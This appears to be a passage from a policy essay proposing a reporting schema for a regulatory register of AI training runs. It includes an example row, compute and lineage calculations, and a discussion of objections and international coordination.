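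Compute alone would be a poor threshold for reporting, because preference tuning can change a model's behaviour with very little of it. Developers would therefore list every run that contributed to a released model in its own row, whatever the run's size. They would report all their other small runs as a quarterly total, giving the number of runs and the chip-hours used.

The schema also needs rules on where a run ends. In this version, a job that stops and resumes from one of its own checkpoints is still the same run, so the 466 interruptions during Meta's Llama 3 training would not create extra rows. A new training stage starts a new row. If engineers change the data, architecture or reward software partway through, they record the change in the existing row. Other rules would work too, as long as everyone used the same ones.

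Here is an invented row for two weeks of reinforcement learning on 1,000 chips:

| Field | Entry | Unit or rule |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 0412 | Permanent code |
| Developer | The company's legal entity identifier | The code that financial firms already use |
| Parents | 0391 (starting weights); 0388 (scored answers) | Run codes, each with its role |
| Stage | Reinforcement learning | Fixed list, with "other" |
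| Start and end | 1 September 2026, 00:00, to 15 September 2026, 00:00 | UTC |
| Active parameters | 100 billion | Weights used for each token |
| Tokens generated | 300 billion | Including discarded attempts |
| Tokens learned from | 100 billion | Including repeats |
| Tokens per step | 20 million | Total across all chips |
| Compute | 1.2 x 10^23 | FLOP, with the version of the counting rules |
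| Chip-hours | 336,000 | Hours, with the type of chip |
| Data | a3c2 | Code for each data set |
| Changes during the run | Reward software, step 2,100 | Type and step |
| Reward check | 0 of 100 | Random reward inputs that contained reasoning text |
| Raw records | Hash 9e41...; kept until September 2028 | Hash of the record log, with a deletion date |

Separating the two token counts lets a regulator check the compute figure:

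```
Generating attempts   2 x 100 billion x 300 billion   = 6.0 x 10^22
Learning from them    6 x 100 billion x 100 billion   = 6.0 x 10^22
Total                                                 = 1.2 x 10^23
```

If each chip had a peak of 10^15 operations per second, 336,000 chip-hours would imply a utilisation of about 10%. That would be suspicious for pre-training, but it seems plausible for reinforcement learning because chips often wait for the longest attempts to finish.

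The reward check records a measurement instead of a policy, because a yes-or-no question would probably not have revealed Anthropic's reward error.

Software could test each row as it arrived, for example by checking that the parents exist and that the compute matches the token counts. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) presents 43 automatic tests of this kind for companies that use generative AI. One checks that the developer of the underlying model has supplied a machine-readable summary of its training data. On two company systems, the tests reproduced everything a manual audit had found and cut the work by about 75%. They also store the reason for each threshold with the result, so a later reviewer can see why a system failed. A row can pass such tests and still be false, so the register also needs a link to hashed records.

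### Two questions the register could answer

Suppose run 0412 produced a released model, and the register holds these rows for its history:

| Run | Parents | Stage | Data | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0350 | None | Pre-training | 22ab | 7.8 x 10^24 |
| 0371 | 0350 | Mid-training | 5d07 | 1.2 x 10^24 |
| 0372 | 0350 | Mid-training | 8c1f | 1.5 x 10^24 |
| 0380 | 0371, 0372 | Merge | None | Negligible |
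| 0388 | 0350 | Training a reward model | 6b90 | 6.0 x 10^21 |
| 0391 | 0380 | Fine-tuning | 77e4 | 6.0 x 10^21 |
| 0412 | 0391, 0388 | Reinforcement learning | a3c2 | 1.2 x 10^23 |

The merge has a row even though it involved no training, because the lineage would otherwise break there.

A regulator might first want to know which released models learned from a data set that turns out to be harmful. Vandendriessche and colleagues give the example of LAION-5B, a large public collection of images in which Stanford researchers found child sexual abuse material. If data set 8c1f had a similar problem, the query would be:

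```
1. Find every run that used 8c1f.                       -> 0372
2. Add every run that has one of these as a parent.     -> 0380
3. Repeat step 2 until no new runs appear.              -> 0391, 0412
4. Find the model filings that name any of these runs.
```

This takes seconds and covers every developer in the register. With the current form, an official would have to rely on each developer having mentioned the data set by name.

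The register could also show which models have passed 10^25 operations in total. Software would trace all the parents of run 0412 and add up their compute, counting each run once:

```
Runs 0350 + 0371 + 0372 + 0391 + 0412   = 1.06 x 10^25
```

The model is just over the threshold, although no single run reaches it. Run 0388 doesn't count because it trained a reward model to score answers, and the European Commission excludes that kind of training.

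### Objections

Training methods change so quickly that a schema can become outdated within a year. The AI Office released its data summary template in July 2025, and the top size band already groups small models with the largest ones. Exact numbers would have lasted longer. The fields for parents, dates and chip-hours will probably last longest, since any method uses chips for some length of time. The list of stages and the reward check would need regular revision. Each row should therefore carry the schema's version number, and developers should be able to choose "other" and explain why. If many developers choose "other", the list needs a new category.

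Trade secrets are a more serious problem. The row contains figures that leading developers keep to themselves, even though it leaves out the learning rate, the proportions of the data mix and the code. A competitor who stole the register could see how large each company's models are and how much reinforcement learning the company does. The regulator could keep the register offline and store companies' names separately, but a thief could probably guess which company had done the largest runs. Accepting rows a few months late would make them less valuable to competitors, but the regulator would then learn nothing from them about runs in progress.

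If each developer protects its data sets by adding its own secret number before hashing, two developers that used the same data set will report different codes, and the first query above will miss one of them. Public data sets could instead use the permanent identifiers that the ODI recommends, so that only private ones need secret codes. If a private data set is sold to several developers, the seller would need to supply the code.

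Cost is a weaker objection, at least for small developers. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) assessed five of the first published data summaries, mostly from open-source developers. Four passed, the best of them from Swiss AI, a public research project, and Microsoft's failed. A training register is more work than a data summary, but small developers would be exempt from it under this proposal. For a large developer, a script could fill in most of a row from the tracker and the cluster's job records. Even if an engineer spent two hours on the rest at $200 an hour, the $400 would be 0.3% of the cost of the smallest run that exceeds the limit. Setting up the script would cost more, especially for a company whose teams use different tools.

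A developer could try to avoid the register by splitting a run. It might train for 8 x 10^22 operations, stop, and call the next 8 x 10^22 a new run. To prevent this, the limit should apply to the total unregistered training behind a set of weights. The second run would then bring the total to 1.6 x 10^23, and both runs would need rows in the register. The same rule would cover a developer that trained several small models separately and merged them.

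Distillation is harder to deal with. A small student model that never leaves the company would have no row, even if most of its ability came from a very large teacher model. Counting the teacher's compute would close this gap but would also require developers to report every small trial that used synthetic text. It seems better to accept the gap and watch the quarterly totals for unusual growth. None of these rules would stop a developer from leaving out a run, which only an independent count of its chips could reveal.

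The final objection is that identical fields make different things look comparable, as the three-band template already does with SmolLM3 and GPT-5.5. Exact numbers help, but even token counts don't compare well between companies whose models split text into tokens differently. The schema could mark which fields are suitable for comparing companies, such as chip-hours on the same type of chip, and which are suitable only for comparing runs within one company.

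Turning the fields into a single score would make the problem worse. Mamirov and colleagues scored Microsoft's public documentation at about 80%, among the best of any provider, while Blankvoort and colleagues failed the company's data summary. Both results may be right, because the two assessments cover different documents and use different criteria. A regulator should use the register to decide which records to request, not to rank developers.

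### Who would maintain it, and how countries could share it

International standards bodies have the widest reach but work slowly. Smith explains that under a 1991 agreement, ISO usually leads on the technical content and CEN adapts it to European law. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists October 2024 as the start of Germany's project on the logging standard, and CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European version. That pace would suit basic definitions, such as what a training run is, but not a list of reinforcement learning methods. ISO also charges for its standards, including 181 Swiss francs for the transparency taxonomy, whereas a reporting schema should be free to read.

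The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce of the companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice. Its members know what their records contain, so they would quickly notice an ambiguous field. But if they wrote the schema, they would be setting the rules for their own reports, and Meta, which has not signed the Code, would have no say. The ODI already complains that the last round of work on the Code relied too heavily on model developers. The AI Office could reasonably control the schema and revise it every year, taking proposals from both the taskforce and independent researchers.

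In the EU, the register would also need a new legal basis. A permanent record of every large run goes beyond checking one developer's compliance, and the AI Act's deletion rule would make it hard to keep. In the meantime, signatories could supply rows voluntarily, which would at least test the definitions.

Countries have already agreed on lists of fields much faster than financial regulators did. Agencies from all seven G7 countries took part in settling the group's minimum elements between August 2025 and February 2026. In July, agencies from more than a dozen countries, including India and South Korea, co-authored CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The G7 probably agreed quickly because its list is voluntary and leaves the details of implementation open. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) says to expect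 changes as AI develops, so the G7 list will also need updating.

Jurisdictions with different laws can share a schema. California's rules start at 10^26 operations and the EU's extra duties at 10^25, but regulators in both places could use the same compute field. If they disagreed about whether to count generated text, they could recalculate the total from the separate token counts.

In *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, written for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Howell and Ifayemi compared eight policy frameworks. They found few conflicts over documentation, mainly because the frameworks specified so little about its form or content, and warned that conflicts could appear as governments added detail. They recommend agreeing early on which models to cover, and not settling for whatever the least demanding country will accept. A small common core with optional national fields would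 reduce that risk, because a country that wanted the reward check could add it without waiting for the others.

Regulators could then compare filings without exchanging them. If a developer had to send the same model filing to California and the EU, each could compute a hash of the file it received and send only the hash to the other. Matching hashes would show that both had received the same file. If the hashes differed, the regulators would have to ask the developer why, because a hash doesn't show what changed and even a corrected typo would alter it.
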